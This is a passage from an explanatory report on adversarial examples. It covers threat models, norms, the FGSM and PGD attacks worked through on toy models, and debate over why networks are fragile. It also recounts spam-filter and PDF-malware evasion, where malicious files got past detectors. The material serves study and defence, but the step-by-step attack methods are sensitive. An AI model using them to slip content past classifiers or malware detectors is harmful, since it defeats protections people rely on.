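# Adversarial Examples: How Inputs That Make AI Models Fail Are Computed, and Why They Are Worse Than Ordinary Data Changes

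## What is an adversarial example, and what is the attacker assumed to know?

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output. It can be a photograph, an email, a road sign or a computer file. Researchers developed most methods for making them on image classifiers, programs that take a picture and return one label from a fixed list. The best-known adversarial example is a picture of a panda.

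GoogLeNet, a Google image classifier from 2014, labels a photograph of a panda "panda" with 57.7% confidence, according to KDnuggets' *Breaking neural networks with adversarial attacks* (2019). In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) added a faint pattern, computed quickly with the fast gradient sign method, to the photograph. GoogLeNet labelled the result "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, though the two pictures look identical to a person. Each input value changed by only 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that a classifier should not react to differences smaller than the precision of its input.

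The panda example demonstrates the basic effect but poses no practical threat. KDnuggets' *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples* points out that the change exists in the 32-bit numbers that go into the network and is too small to alter the 8-bit version of the image, so an attacker who had to upload an ordinary image file could not deliver it. Later attacks do survive the conversion to 8 bits.

### From pixels to a label

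A toy model can show what the attacker computes. Suppose a "photograph" has four pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1, and the model labels it panda, gibbon or ostrich. For each label, the model multiplies each pixel's brightness by a weight and adds up the results to get a raw score, called a logit. When all four pixels are at 0.5, the logits are 2 for panda, 1 for gibbon and 0 for ostrich.

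| Label | Weights on the four pixels | Logit | Probability | Logit after attack | Probability after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 3, 1, −1, 1 | 2.0 | 66.5% | 1.1 | 31.3% |
| Gibbon | −1, 2, 2, −1 | 1.0 | 24.5% | 1.7 | 57.1% |
| Ostrich | 1, −1, 1, −1 | 0.0 | 9.0% | 0.1 | 11.5% |

The softmax function turns logits into probabilities. It raises the number $e$ to the power of each logit and divides by the total, so that the results are positive and add up to one:

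$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The loss is a number that is high when the output is far from a stated label. For classifiers, it is usually the cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gives that label. If the correct label is panda, the loss here is −ln 0.665, or about 0.41.

An attacker keeps the network's weights fixed and changes the picture to raise the loss, whereas training changes the weights to lower it. To choose the changes, the attacker uses the input gradient, which lists how fast the loss changes as each pixel gets brighter. For the toy picture, the gradient is roughly (−1.16, 0.06, 0.91, −0.67). Slightly brightening the third pixel therefore raises the loss, brightening the first or fourth lowers it, and brightening the second has little effect. Backpropagation, the same algorithm used in training, computes the whole gradient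 in one forward pass and one backward pass, even for a real network with hundreds of thousands of input values.

The attacker darkens the first pixel by 0.2, brightens the third by 0.2 and darkens the fourth by 0.1. The loss rises to 1.16, and the model now classifies the image as "gibbon".

### The attack as an optimisation problem

The change that the attacker adds is called the perturbation, written $\delta$. Here it is (−0.2, 0, 0.2, −0.1). Choosing it by hand works for four pixels, but for real images the attacker hands the choice to a search algorithm, and there are two common ways to state what the algorithm should look for. Write $x$ for the original input, $y$ for its correct label, $f$ for the classifier, $\theta$ for its parameters and $J$ for the loss. One way is to fix a perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ and do as much damage as possible within it:

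$$\max_{\delta}\; J(\theta, x+\delta, y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\| \le \varepsilon$$

The other is to insist on a wrong answer and look for the smallest change that produces one:

$$\min_{\delta}\; \|\delta\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+\delta) \ne y$$

In both cases $x+\delta$ must still be a valid image, with every pixel between 0 and 1.

Nobody can solve either problem exactly for most interesting models. Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot (2018) note in *Making Machine Learning Robust Against Adversarial Inputs* that gradient-guided searches still find inputs that fool the model, presumably because a perturbation doesn't have to be the best one to work.

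The smallest change that causes a mistake measures how fragile a model is, but it is a poor guide to what an attacker would do. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, call it a misconception that adversarial examples should be minimal, since an attacker who can change an input by a given amount would sensibly use all of it to cause a confident mistake. An input that only just crosses the boundary between two labels is also easy to stop, because the defender can shift the boundary a little.

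The double bars stand for a norm, a rule for measuring the size of a list of numbers, and the choice of norm determines what counts as "small". Three norms are most common in this field. The L0 norm counts the values that changed, which is 3 for the toy perturbation, though L0 is not strictly a norm. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length, √(0.04 + 0 + 0.04 + 0.01) = 0.3. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any one value, 0.2.

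The choice of norm determines which changes the attacker may make. An L0 budget limits the attacker to a few pixels but lets each change completely, while an L∞ budget lets every pixel change a little. The toy attack just fits an L2 budget of 0.3 but exceeds an L∞ budget of 0.1, so an accuracy figure "under attack" means little without both the norm and $\varepsilon$. Carlini and Wagner's *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) introduced separate attacks for L0, L2 and L∞. Most work now uses L2 or L∞, according to *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026).

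### What the attacker wants

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, so that $f(x+\delta) \ne y$, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives the particular wrong answer $t$ that the attacker chose, so that $f(x+\delta) = t$. The toy attack above succeeded as an untargeted attack, but it would have failed as a targeted attack if the attacker had chosen "ostrich" as $t$.

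*Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) gives a case where the difference matters. An intruder wants to get into a secure building by fooling its face-recognition system. Being mistaken for a random stranger doesn't help, because the stranger cannot get in either. The system has to identify the intruder as someone with access. An attacker who only wants to avoid being identified can settle for any wrong name.

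Terminology varies in older papers. Biggio and Roli use "targeted" for attacks on particular samples or users, and call an attack that forces one chosen label "error-specific". This report calls the second kind "targeted", as is now common in work on neural networks.

### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's structure and parameters and can therefore compute its gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker can at most send inputs and see outputs, like a customer of a paid online service. White-box access to a company's private model is often unrealistic, but it is useful to assume as a worst case. If a model withstands an attacker who knows everything about it, the defender doesn't need to worry about which details have leaked.

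"Black-box" covers a wide range of situations, and Goodfellow complains that papers use the term inconsistently. The attacker may or may not know the training algorithm or the network's architecture, and may or may not be able to send test inputs. An attacker who can send them may see a probability for every label or only the top label. These details change how hard the attack is, so anyone making a claim about a black-box attack needs to state them.

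Attackers always know something about their target. Biggio and Roli observe that a person attacking an animal classifier knows that the inputs are pixels and that the training data were pictures of animals. The attacker can therefore collect similar pictures and train a surrogate, a model that the attacker controls and can attack in place of the real one.

Two more assumptions usually go unstated. The first is that the attacker tampers with inputs after training has finished. Tampering with the training data is a different attack, called poisoning, which NIST (2025), the US standards agency, classifies separately. The second is that the defender moves first, publishing a model that the attacker then studies. This case is hard to defend against, and Goodfellow gives it as the main reason the problem remained unsolved in 2018. If the attacker has to commit to a method first, the defender can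 train on examples of it and, in Goodfellow's experience, usually wins.

### From spam filters to neural networks

Spammers were making adversarial examples before the term existed. They misspelled words that filters associated with spam and added words typical of legitimate email. Dalvi and colleagues studied these attacks formally in 2004, followed shortly by Lowd and Meek. According to Biggio and Roli, these papers dealt with linear filters, which add up a weight for each word much as the toy model does for each pixel. The attacker changes the words with the largest weights first and keeps the message readable.

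Nonlinear models can be evaded too, although researchers hoped for some years that they would be safer. Early in 2013, Šrndić and Laskov reported that their most aggressive evasion strategy had worked on only 0.025% of malicious PDF files against a nonlinear detector, but they had in effect designed the attack for linear models. Later that year, in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013) evaded nonlinear detectors and neural networks by following the classifier's own gradient while keeping the modified file within a maximum distance of the original.

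Their PDF experiment also shows how much the changes an attacker can make depend on the type of data. The detectors counted keywords in a file's structure. Deleting a keyword risks corrupting the file, while adding one is easy, so the experiment only let the attacker add keywords. Adding 5 to 10 got malicious files past a linear detector almost every time. An attacker who didn't know the detector's parameters and trained a surrogate model on just 100 files did only slightly worse.

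Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues reached the same result by accident at the end of 2013, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They were trying to understand what image networks had learned, and looked for the smallest change to an image that would change its label. According to Biggio and Roli, they expected the background or the object's shape to change. The changes they found were almost invisible. In one demonstration, they altered assorted photographs so that AlexNet, a leading network of the time, labelled every one an ostrich.

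The ostrich paper caught the field's attention partly because of its timing. Around 2013, image classifiers had begun to match people on standard tests. Goodfellow, one of the paper's co-authors, remarks that before then classifiers usually made mistakes, so few people were interested in another way of causing them. He coined the term "adversarial example" while helping to write the paper, and people have disagreed about what the term means ever since.

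### Competing definitions

In the narrow sense an adversarial example is an ordinary input $x$ plus a small perturbation, giving a new input $x'$ that the model gets wrong. "Gets wrong" turns out to be ambiguous. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sorted the literature by what each paper compares the model's new answer with. Writing $c$ for the true label, the options are:

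- **Prediction change:** the answer differs from the model's own earlier answer, $f(x') \ne f(x)$.
- **Corrupted instance:** the answer differs from the true label of the original, $f(x') \ne c(x)$.
- **Error region:** the answer differs from the true label of the altered input, $f(x') \ne c(x')$.

If an attacker redraws a handwritten 3 until it really is a 7, and a model correctly labels it 7, the new image still counts as an adversarial example under the prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions. Only the error-region definition excludes it, which is why Diochnos and colleagues prefer that definition. Under it, a perfect classifier has no adversarial examples, whereas under the other two it can have them if the attacker's budget is large enough to change what the picture shows.

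The three definitions agree whenever the model was right on the original input and the perturbation is too small to change the true label. Both conditions nearly always hold when models are accurate and perturbation budgets are small, so the choice of definition makes little difference in most experiments. It matters more in theoretical work, where Diochnos and colleagues found that the definitions can lead to quite different bounds for the same learning problem.

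The condition about the true label also explains why researchers limit the norm. Scoring a model on altered pictures requires the right answer for each one, and paying people to label them all is slow and expensive. A norm limit keeps each altered picture close to its original, so researchers can copy the original's label. Goodfellow insists that $\varepsilon$ should be as large as it can be without changing what the picture shows, and that the goal was never to make the change invisible.

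The choice of norm affects how large a perturbation budget can be before the label copied from the original image may be wrong. Goodfellow compared distances in MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. Random noise of up to 0.3 per pixel moves a 4 by 4.8 in the L2 norm, and the image is still plainly a 4. But a certain 4 and a certain 9 are only 2.83 apart, so an L2 budget large enough to include the noise also lets an attacker turn that 4 into the 9, making the copied label false. In the L∞ norm, the noise measures 0.3 and the closest pair of different digits is 0.76 apart, so a budget between the two can include the noise without reaching an image of a different digit in the collection.

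Goodfellow calls this setup a "toy game" that is useful for basic research. Its rules are clear, and defenders have found it extremely hard to win. Real attackers have no reason to follow those rules. Someone who wants a car to misread a stop sign can put stickers on it, even if the stickers exceed the game's L∞ limit. A failure within the limit is still a real mistake on an input with a known label, but a model that makes no mistakes there may still fail on everything outside it.

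That is one reason for the much broader definition in OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017), under which an adversarial example is any input that an attacker deliberately designs to make a model err. Goodfellow, who helped write it, notes that such an input need not be a slightly altered copy of another, and that mistakes are judged against the correct answer, which human perception only approximates. He also notes that the attempt may fail, so a model can have an error rate on adversarial examples. The EU's AI Act uses similar wording, describing adversarial examples as "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake" in the text at artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*.

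If the definition sets no limit on the size of the change, only intent separates adversarial examples from other inputs that fool a model. Goodfellow's example is a phone photo of an apple in a mesh bag, which a state-of-the-art vision model tagged only as "material". The lecture first uses the photo to show that natural but unusual data can fool a model. A few slides later, it counts the photo as an adversarial example because Goodfellow went out of his way to find a strange setting. The AI Act also relies on intent. As Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) read it in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, the Act's cybersecurity rules cover deliberate attacks and its robustness rules cover unintended errors.

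A natural distribution shift, unlike an attack, is a difference between the training data and the data in use that nobody designed to cause errors. In an example from Nolte and colleagues, a new X-ray machine may produce images in a different format from those the model was trained on.

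## Why does a computed change do more damage than random noise of the same size?

Random noise has little effect on an image classifier unless there is a lot of it. Szegedy and colleagues trained three small networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and each misread about 2% of the test digits. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.06 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, raised the error to between 2.2% and 2.6%. Changes of the same average size, computed for the network under attack, raised it to 100%.

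Even much larger random noise can do less damage than a computed change. In another comparison, noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the digits hardly readable, but 51% of the images still got the right label. Computed changes of about 0.06, roughly one-sixteenth the size of the noise, reduced accuracy to 0%.

The best-known explanation, from Goodfellow and colleagues, is that neural networks behave too much like linear models. In a linear model, you can calculate by hand how much more damage a computed change does than random noise of the same size.

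### The linear argument

A linear model with a single score computes $w \cdot x$, where $w$ is the list of weights and $x$ is the input. In the toy model with four pixels, the score is the gibbon logit minus the panda logit. Its weights are −4, 1, 3 and −2, and the label changes from panda to gibbon when the score rises above zero.

A perturbation $\delta$ changes the score by $w \cdot \delta$, the sum of each pixel's change times its weight. An L∞ budget lets every pixel change by up to $\varepsilon$ regardless of what the others do, so the attacker can settle each pixel separately. Pixels with a positive weight go up by $\varepsilon$ and pixels with a negative weight go down by $\varepsilon$. This perturbation is $\varepsilon\,\text{sign}(w)$, and no other within the budget moves the score further:

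$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} w \cdot \delta \;=\; \varepsilon \sum_i |w_i| \;=\; \varepsilon \|w\|_1$$

The L1 norm $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the weights' absolute values.

Now suppose that a coin flip decides whether each pixel goes up or down by $\varepsilon$. Every pixel changes as much as before, but the pushes on the score mostly cancel. Their average is zero. Since the variances of independent pushes add up, the typical movement (the standard deviation) is

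$$\varepsilon \sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2} \;=\; \varepsilon \|w\|_2$$

With four pixels the difference is small. The toy weights have an L1 norm of 10 and an L2 norm of about 5.5, so the computed change moves the score only about 1.8 times as far as typical noise. If a coin flip decides whether each pixel goes up or down, the noise matches the computed change one time in 16.

A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, has 150,528 input values. Suppose every weight has size 0.001 and $\varepsilon$ is 8/255, or about 0.031. The computed change moves the score by 0.031 × 0.001 × 150,528, which is about 4.7. Random noise typically moves it by 0.031 × 0.001 × √150,528, which is about 0.012. If the score is the difference between two logits, the computed change multiplies the odds of one label against the other by about 110, while the noise shifts them by about 1%. Random noise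 does even a hundredth of the computed change's damage only about once in 20,000 tries.

The ratio between the two is √150,528, or about 388. In general it is $\|w\|_1 / \|w\|_2$, which equals √n for n weights of equal size and is smaller when the weights are uneven. If only 1% of the weights in the example were nonzero, the ratio would be 39.

Under an L2 budget, the best perturbation of length $r$ points along $w$ and moves the score by $r\|w\|_2$, while a random perturbation of the same length typically moves it by $r\|w\|_2/\sqrt{n}$. The ratio is therefore √n whatever the weights are. MNIST images have 784 pixels, so √n is 28, and noise should need a standard deviation of about 28 × 0.06, or 1.7, to match the computed changes. Szegedy and colleagues' 49% error at a standard deviation of 1 is reasonably close to that rough estimate, since noise can push a digit towards any of nine wrong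 labels.

### The fast gradient sign method

A deep network has no single list of weights to read off. But close to a given image $x$, the loss behaves approximately like a linear function of the input:

$$J(\theta, x+\delta, y) \;\approx\; J(\theta, x, y) + \nabla_x J(\theta, x, y) \cdot \delta$$

This is the same problem as before, with the input gradient $\nabla_x J$ in place of the weights. The best perturbation for the approximation is therefore $\varepsilon$ times the sign of the gradient, and Goodfellow and colleagues named the resulting attack the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

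$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\text{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

To carry it out, the attacker:

1. computes the input gradient for the correct label (one forward and one backward pass);
2. replaces each entry of the gradient with its sign;
3. multiplies by $\varepsilon$, adds the result to the image and clips any pixel that has left the range from 0 to 1.

That is about the cost of training on one image once. Szegedy and colleagues' earlier attack had to run an optimiser for each image.

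For the toy photograph with $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the gradient (−1.16, 0.06, 0.91, −0.67) has the signs −, +, +, −, so the pixels go from 0.5 to 0.3, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.3. The probability of "gibbon" rises to 67.6%, compared with 57.1% for the hand-made attack, whose largest change was also 0.2. The computed attack does better because it changes every pixel by the full 0.2, including the second one, where the gradient is close to zero. The loss rises by 0.98, more than the 0.56 predicted by the linear approximation, because cross-entropy curves upwards even though the toy model's logits are linear.

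For logistic regression, which has two labels and one score, this curvature makes no difference and FGSM is exact. With the labels written as $y = 1$ and $y = -1$, the loss is

$$\log\left(1 + e^{-y(w \cdot x + b)}\right)$$

where $b$ is a constant. The loss goes up whenever $y(w \cdot x + b)$ goes down. Its gradient always points along $w$ or directly against it, wherever the image lies, and taking the sign throws away the only part that varies. FGSM then returns $-y\,\varepsilon\,\text{sign}(w)$, which is the best perturbation from the linear argument (leaving aside the clipping). With three or more labels, the gradient blends the weights of several labels in proportions that depend on the image, so the guarantee is lost even for a linear model.

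In a deep network, the slope changes as the input changes. Many networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass positive numbers through unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network is exactly linear until some unit switches on or off, and then it has a new slope. FGSM measures the slope once, at the original image, and uses that slope for the whole step.

Goodfellow and colleagues expected this to work anyway because designers make networks close to linear on purpose, since linear behaviour makes them easier to train. Their experiments supported them. Logistic regression trained to tell 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6% on ordinary MNIST digits and 99% under FGSM with $\varepsilon = 0.25$. That is a large budget, but MNIST pixels mostly record ink or no ink, and people still read the altered digits without difficulty. Other models did little better:

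| Model | Images | ε | Error under FGSM | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear softmax classifier | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |
| Radial basis function network | MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |

Units in a maxout network output the largest of several linear functions, so the network is piecewise linear. CIFAR-10 is a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, and its $\varepsilon$ applies to rescaled pixel values. Unlike the other networks, the radial basis function network is strongly nonlinear, because its units respond only to inputs near a stored point. It was wrong on more than half the attacked digits, but its confidence fell almost to zero, as one would expect if linearity causes the confident mistakes. Goodfellow and colleagues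 built deeper models nonlinear enough to resist the attack, but couldn't train them to low error even on the training set.

Training with random noise is also a poor way to prepare a model for an attack. A maxout network trained on digits with $\varepsilon$ randomly added to or subtracted from each pixel still misclassified 86.2% of FGSM examples. When the noise was drawn uniformly from the range between −$\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$, the error rate was 90.4%. Training on FGSM examples cut it to 17.9%. The linear argument explains this too, because random noise hardly changes the score, so the noisy digits are barely harder to classify than the clean ones.

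### Random directions and curved boundaries

The √n gap depends on the shape of the decision boundary, the surface in input space where the model's answer switches from one label to another, so the model doesn't have to be linear everywhere. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) proves the gap for linear classifiers, whose boundaries are flat. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) extends the result to boundaries that curve only slightly.

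Write $\|r^*\|$ for the L2 distance from an image to the nearest boundary and $d$ for the number of input values. The 2016 result is that someone who walks from the image in a random direction must go about $\sqrt{d}\,\|r^*\|$ before the label changes. It also covers a halfway case, in which chance picks $m$ directions and the attacker searches for the best combination of them. The distance is then about

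$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{m}}\;\|r^*\|$$

The case $m = 1$ is random noise, and $m = d$ is the worst case. An attacker confined to a random 1% of the dimensions needs a perturbation only 10 times the minimum size, which may still be invisible. Fawzi and colleagues demonstrated a constrained attack with a perturbation built entirely from faint copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016", and the classifier labelled the result "pineapple".

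The theorem needs the boundary to be flat enough. Fawzi and colleagues measure curvature $\kappa$ by fitting balls against the boundary from either side. If the largest ball that fits at the tightest spot has radius $R$, then $\kappa = 1/R$. The condition, for each label whose boundary is reasonably close, is

$$\kappa\,\|r\| \;\le\; \frac{0.2}{\zeta}\cdot\frac{m}{d}$$

where $\|r\|$ is the distance to that boundary and $\zeta$ is a number that approaches 1 as $m$ grows. A rough calculation shows why $d$ appears. Random noise has to travel about $\sqrt{d}\,\|r\|$, nearly all of it sideways, and over that distance a surface of radius $R$ bends away from its tangent plane by about $d\|r\|^2/2R$. This is small next to $\|r\|$ only if $R$ is much larger than $d\|r\|/2$. For fully random noise on an image with 150,528 values, the theorem asks for a radius at least 750,000 times the distance to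 the boundary.

There is only partial evidence that real networks meet this demanding condition. Fawzi and colleagues compared the formula with measured distances for several networks, averaging over 1,000 images for each. For values of $m$ from a quarter of $d$ down to a hundredth, the measured distances were on average between 1.00 and 1.10 times the predicted ones. They didn't measure the curvature directly, which is hard in so many dimensions. Two-dimensional slices through the boundaries looked nearly flat except where three labels meet, and were flat enough to satisfy the condition with $m$ at about a thousandth of $d$. For fully random noise, the formula therefore relies more on extrapolation than on a checked assumption. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) later derived bounds for other kinds of noise, including noise spread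 evenly over an L∞ budget. These bounds also matched the behaviour of deep image classifiers.

### What the linear explanation predicts well

If networks are nearly linear, any large enough step in roughly the right direction should fool them, and a longer step should work too. Goodfellow and colleagues checked this by moving an image of a 4 along its FGSM direction and recording all ten logits. The logits followed almost straight lines with a few bends, and the wrong answers persisted over a wide range of $\varepsilon$. Szegedy and colleagues had earlier suggested that adversarial examples occupy tiny pockets scattered through input space, like the rational numbers among the reals, so an attacker would have to land on one precisely. Goodfellow's test covers only one image, but FGSM's high success rates are hard to explain if the pockets are tiny.

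Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues (2017) ran a broader check in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial Examples*. For every MNIST test image, they used the slopes of the logits to predict the smallest $\varepsilon$ that would fool the network, then compared it with the true value. The predictions were very good when a small change was enough to fool the network, and became less accurate as the required change grew.

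*A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2021) later proved a version of the claim for networks with random weights and inputs of length √d, where d is the number of input dimensions. The size of the output and the length of its gradient are both typically around 1, and the gradient barely changes over distances much shorter than √d. A single gradient step of roughly constant length is therefore enough to flip the sign of the output, and that step is about √d times shorter than the input.

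The proof explains both why adversarial examples exist and why they are easy to find. General arguments about high-dimensional geometry explain only why they exist, as *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) points out while extending the result to networks with more layers. Both results apply to networks whose weights are still random, as they are before training, and nobody uses untrained networks. *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training* (2022) is somewhat closer to practice because it covers "lazy" training, in which the weights stay so near their starting values that the network remains almost linear in them.

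### Where the linear explanation falls short

Tanay and Griffin (2016) object to the argument in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*. The effect of the perturbation, $w \cdot \delta$, grows with the number of pixels, but so does the score $w \cdot x$ that it has to overcome. They enlarged MNIST's 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200 and trained a linear classifier on each size. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%, and fooling either one on 99% of the digits took a change of about 0.16 per pixel.

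This is a good objection to the idea that extra pixels by themselves make adversarial examples less visible, but it doesn't change the comparison with noise. For a linear classifier, √n rises from 28 to 200 when the images are enlarged, so noise becomes weaker relative to a computed change. Enlarged digits also contain no new detail. In 2026, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues used photographs scaled down from high-resolution originals and found that adversarial examples do get easier to make as resolution rises, though they did not determine why.

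Tanay and Griffin also constructed a linear problem with no adversarial examples. The images are 100 by 100 pixels. The left half is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear classifier trained on them gives almost no weight to the left half and about the same weight to every pixel on the right. To reach the boundary, an attacker has to turn the right half grey, and a person would then be unsure of the class too. The computed change is still about 70 times as effective as random noise of the same size, since 5,000 pixels affect the output and √5,000 is about 71, but it has to be very large to reach the boundary. Linearity explains the advantage over noise, but whether a small computed change is enough to cause an error also depends on how far apart the classes are along the direction that the model uses.

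Cubuk and colleagues emphasize that distance. In their approximation, the smallest $\varepsilon$ that fools a model is the gap between its top two logits divided by the rate at which the attack closes the gap. Many images have a very small gap, and the extra error caused by FGSM grew almost in proportion to $\varepsilon$ when $\varepsilon$ was small. This held for linear models, deep networks and even networks trained on randomly shuffled labels, so they conclude that neither depth nor high dimension causes the problem. That conclusion is too strong. Their result explains why the curves have a common shape, but how small the harmful $\varepsilon$ is still depends on the rate in the denominator, which is the subject of the linear argument.

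The linear argument also doesn't explain why training produces weights that a small change can exploit. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) blame classifiers that are too inflexible for their task. In their example, each image contains one vertical or horizontal line, and the images with vertical lines are very slightly brighter overall. A linear classifier can sort the images perfectly by adding up the brightness, but an attacker can fool it by shifting every pixel by an imperceptible amount. A quadratic classifier can detect the line's direction, so an attacker has to redraw the line to fool it.

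Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that ordinary photographs are full of patterns like that faint brightness, which predict the label well but which a small perturbation can reverse. To test this, they took a network already trained to resist attacks and used it to rebuild the CIFAR-10 training images so that they contained mainly the patterns that network relied on. They then trained a new network on these images in the ordinary way. Under attack with an L2 budget of 0.25, it classified about 48% of the original test images correctly, compared with 4.5% for a network trained on the original images. Its accuracy on clean images was lower, at 85% compared with 95%. Changing only the training data had made the network much harder to fool, which an explanation based only on the linearity of networks would not predict.

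Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, look for the sensitive directions inside the network. A network often represents more features than it has dimensions, so the directions for different features overlap, and changing one feature also changes others. They demonstrated this on small, fully linear networks. When the networks had to squeeze many classes into few dimensions, attacks succeeded, and the perturbations closely matched those predicted from the overlaps. When equally linear networks had a dimension for every class, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. In image classifiers, the link was strong when something squeezed the classes into few dimensions. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between predicted and actual attack patterns was 0.89 when the classes had to pass through a layer with two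 dimensions, and 0.16 when the layer had ten. Without any narrow layer, the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79 as the researchers strengthened weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights that reduces the number of dimensions a network uses. Overlap can cause adversarial examples, but it may be a minor cause in networks with more than enough dimensions.

Tanay and Griffin give a geometric explanation. A boundary can separate the data well but still be tilted so that it lies close to the data in directions along which the data hardly vary. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) also gives a geometric account.

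The linear approximation can also fail. Ilyas and colleagues note that some adversarial examples lie where the network is far from linear, and that making classifiers less linear hasn't made them more robust. Goodfellow and colleagues reached a 17.9% error by training on FGSM examples, but only against FGSM. Bubeck and colleagues note that networks trained this way resist a single gradient step but still fail when the attacker takes several smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one.

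## How is a strong attack computed when the size of the change is fixed?

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, replaces the single large step of FGSM with many small ones and computes a new gradient before each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, proposed it as the reference attack for the field. It still had that role in late 2026, according to *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026). For an L∞ budget $\varepsilon$, the attacker:

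1. adds a random amount between −$\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$ to every pixel of the original image, to get a starting point;
2. computes the input gradient at the current point;
3. moves every pixel by a fixed step size $\alpha$, up or down according to the sign of the gradient;
4. brings any pixel that is now more than $\varepsilon$ from its original value back to the edge of the allowed range (the projection), and clips any pixel outside the range from 0 to 1;
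5. repeats steps 2 to 4 a set number of times;
6. restarts from a new random point, if there is time, and keeps the best result.

With $\Pi$ standing for the projection and clipping, one step is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha\,\text{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right)$$

The attack is called "descent" even though it increases the loss, because it minimizes the negative of the loss. For an L2 budget, each step follows the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length, and the projection shortens any perturbation longer than $\varepsilon$.

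PGD grew out of the basic iterative method of Kurakin and colleagues, which starts from the original image. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (Tao, Long and colleagues, 2025) describes that method as dividing the budget $\varepsilon$ equally among $T$ steps, so each step has size $\alpha = \varepsilon/T$. The steps therefore can't add up to more than $\varepsilon$.

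### Three steps by hand

Suppose a photograph has two pixels, both at 0.5, and the model has two labels. Its score is the gibbon logit minus the panda logit:

$$s(x) = 10x_1 + 10x_2 - 13 - 30\max(0,\; x_2 - 0.65)$$

The last term is a single ReLU, which switches on when the second pixel rises above 0.65. The loss for the correct label, panda, rises whenever the score rises, so the attacker can use the signs of the score's slopes. While the ReLU is off, the slopes are 10 and 10, and brightening either pixel helps the attacker. Once it is on, they are 10 and −20, so brightening the first pixel still helps, but the attacker has to darken the second.

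With $\varepsilon = 0.3$, FGSM brightens both pixels to 0.8. PGD takes steps of 0.1, and in this example it starts from the original image to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Point | Pixels | Signs of the gradient there | Score | Probability of gibbon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5, 0.5 | +, + | −3.0 | 4.7% |
| After FGSM | 0.8, 0.8 | +, − | −1.5 | 18.2% |
| After PGD step 1 | 0.6, 0.6 | +, + | −1.0 | 26.9% |
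| After PGD step 2 | 0.7, 0.7 | +, − | −0.5 | 37.8% |
| After PGD step 3 | 0.8, 0.6 | +, + | 1.0 | 73.1% |

FGSM fails because it relies on the slope at the original image and overshoots the point where the slope changes. PGD also overshoots at step 2, but the next gradient has a minus sign for the second pixel, so the third step corrects the overshoot.

A fourth step would move the pixels to 0.9 and 0.7. The first value is out of bounds, so the projection returns it to 0.8, and the score at (0.8, 0.7) drops to 0.5. The fifth step goes back to (0.8, 0.6), and the attack then alternates between these two points. It never reaches the best point, (0.8, 0.65), where the score is 1.5, but it still succeeds because both points fool the model.

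Gradients in real networks can turn just as quickly. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, recorded PGD runs against small networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing. In one network already trained on PGD examples with $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the cosine similarity between the first two gradients of a run averaged only 0.20, where 1 would mean that they pointed the same way. For a network trained with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the average was 0.76.

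The extra steps also make the attack stronger on undefended networks. In *Binary Iterative Method for Non-targeted Adversarial Attack*, Goyal and Chaudhari (2026) attacked Inception v3, a Google image classifier, using 1,000 ImageNet photographs. Its accuracy was 95.8% on the clean photographs, 35.6% under FGSM and 2.5% under the basic iterative method.

### Step size, number of steps, restarts and momentum

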